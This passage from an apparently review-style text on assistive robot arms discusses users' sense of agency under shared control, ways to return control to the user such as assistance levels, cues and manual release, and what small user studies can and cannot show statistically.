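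In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a cursor. Participants' ratings of control had fallen slightly by the time automation reached 80%, and fell further above 90%. Collier and colleagues' participants lost most of their sense of agency at much lower levels of automation. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone following a target wants the cursor in the same place, so good automation rarely moves it unexpectedly. But a person reaching for a cup may have a particular route in mind, and even correct help can depart from it.

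Liang and colleagues found that participants with assistance gave higher ratings of control than those without it. The 30 participants used two handles to control two robot arms. One group of ten had no assistance. In the other two groups, the robot sometimes took over one arm, moved it towards an object and then returned control. One of these groups got help based on the positions of the arms and objects, and the other got help when software detected signs of frustration, stress or fatigue.

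| | No assistance | Help based on position | Help based on emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall control, out of 10 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Mental workload, easiest task | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of the hardest task completed | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Liang and colleagues report no significance tests for these ratings, and different people used each system, so the ranking could be due to chance. The software identified the operator's emotional state correctly only 26% of the time, so it is hard to attribute the higher ratings to well-timed help. The group that felt most in control also completed the least of the hardest task. Ratings for direct steering hardly differed between the groups, so people may have rated how capable they felt rather than how closely the arms followed their commands.

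A user's sense of agency can also come from decisions made before the robot moves. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked people to rate four levels of robot autonomy. A robot that the user had programmed largely preserved the user's sense of agency even though it acted autonomously, but involving a third party in programming or operating the robot affected that sense. Participants more strongly preferred robots that prioritized user control in high-risk situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. A wheelchair user who chooses how far the arm stays from the jug might therefore object less when the arm stops at that distance, although the study didn't test overrides.

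### Ways to return control

Users can control how much the robot helps by setting an assistance level, but changing it takes effort. Few of Collier and colleagues' participants adjusted the dial during an attempt, even though they had a hand free to do so. Someone who steers with one switch would have to stop steering to adjust it. The level is probably better as a saved setting, with a quick way to change it on a bad day. Turning assistance down should leave the collision filter on, because a user who is tired of the robot choosing the wrong cup hasn't asked it to stop preventing collisions.

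Explaining an override can prevent a struggle over the controls if the user notices the explanation. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* (2026), a review of factory systems, says workers should know when assistance is active, what the robot is controlling and how to recover manual control. Liang and colleagues displayed an on-screen message when assistance started, but participants overlooked it because they were concentrating on the camera view, and some briefly fought the robot.

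A user could hear speech while watching the gripper, but speech can be intrusive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that participants preferred a voice interface when eating alone and a web interface when eating with someone else.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the handle also moved with the assisted arm, which gave the user a physical cue. Users can feel this cue without looking away, but it doesn't explain why the robot has intervened. It is also unsuitable for someone who has little feeling in their hands or steers with their head. The comparator model suggests that timing matters too, because a cue given before the robot turns away from the jug lets the user expect the turn, instead of explaining it after it has surprised them.

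A manual release is the most direct option because it doesn't depend on the robot detecting its own mistake. In Liang and colleagues' study, operators could stop an assisted movement and return to manual control. In Collier and colleagues' design, letting go of the joystick stopped the arm, so the release needed no extra button. But the user has to keep the stick deflected for the whole movement, which may tire the people who most need help.

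An evaluator can test these options by signalling participants at an unexpected moment to take back control, then measuring how long they take, how many inputs they need and how far the arm travels in the meantime. Some trials should start near the jug, where a release that leaves the user in the wrong joystick mode could cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

### What small studies can support

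Of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' survey, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user study or an informal demonstration by the researchers. Among the rest, the median was 10 participants. The survey covered two journals and one conference in general robotics and left out the main conference on human–robot interaction, so it may understate the amount of user testing.

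Ten people are enough to reveal large effects and obvious faults. If each person tries two methods, a standard paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as large as the standard deviation of the individual differences. With 24 people, it has the same chance of detecting a difference about 0.6 times as large. With separate groups of ten, as in Liang and colleagues' study, the difference has to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. A smaller effect on agency could easily go undetected, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean an override did no harm.

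Preferences are just as uncertain. In a study of ten people, nine must prefer the same robot to reject the hypothesis of no overall preference at the usual 5% threshold (p = .02), and eight are not enough (p = .11).

Estimating how often rare accidents happen takes far more attempts than a small user study provides. If ten people make five attempts each without a collision, the true collision rate could still be nearly 6%, even if every attempt is independent. At 30 reaches a day, that would be almost two collisions. A study this size can show how people respond to overrides, but evidence that a filter prevents collisions has to come mainly from longer simulations and repeated tests on the real arm.

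Non-disabled participants can expose software faults and show whether one method beats another with the same joystick, but they can't show how much help a wheelchair user needs, how tiring that user finds the controls, or which overrides the user would accept. Nanavati and colleagues report that nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the relevant disability. They attribute this partly to recruitment and transport, which are difficult and take time that research schedules often don't allow.

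Researchers can reduce these obstacles. Goldau and colleagues reached their 24 participants in four days by taking the robot to a trade fair for rehabilitation and care, and recorded 81 trials with three input devices. They had to deal with noise, interruptions and wireless problems, and they reached fewer participants whenever the robot was out of order. Remote studies don't require participants to travel, and they work for joystick or cursor control, although people may judge a collision differently when the arm isn't beside them.

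When only a few disabled users can take part, repeated sessions will reveal more than a single visit. Each person can alternate between methods over several days, so the evaluator can distinguish a consistent preference from the effects of practice or fatigue. Nanavati and colleagues learned from long-term partners that the strength of a person's voice can vary enough from day to day to change how accurately speech software recognises it.
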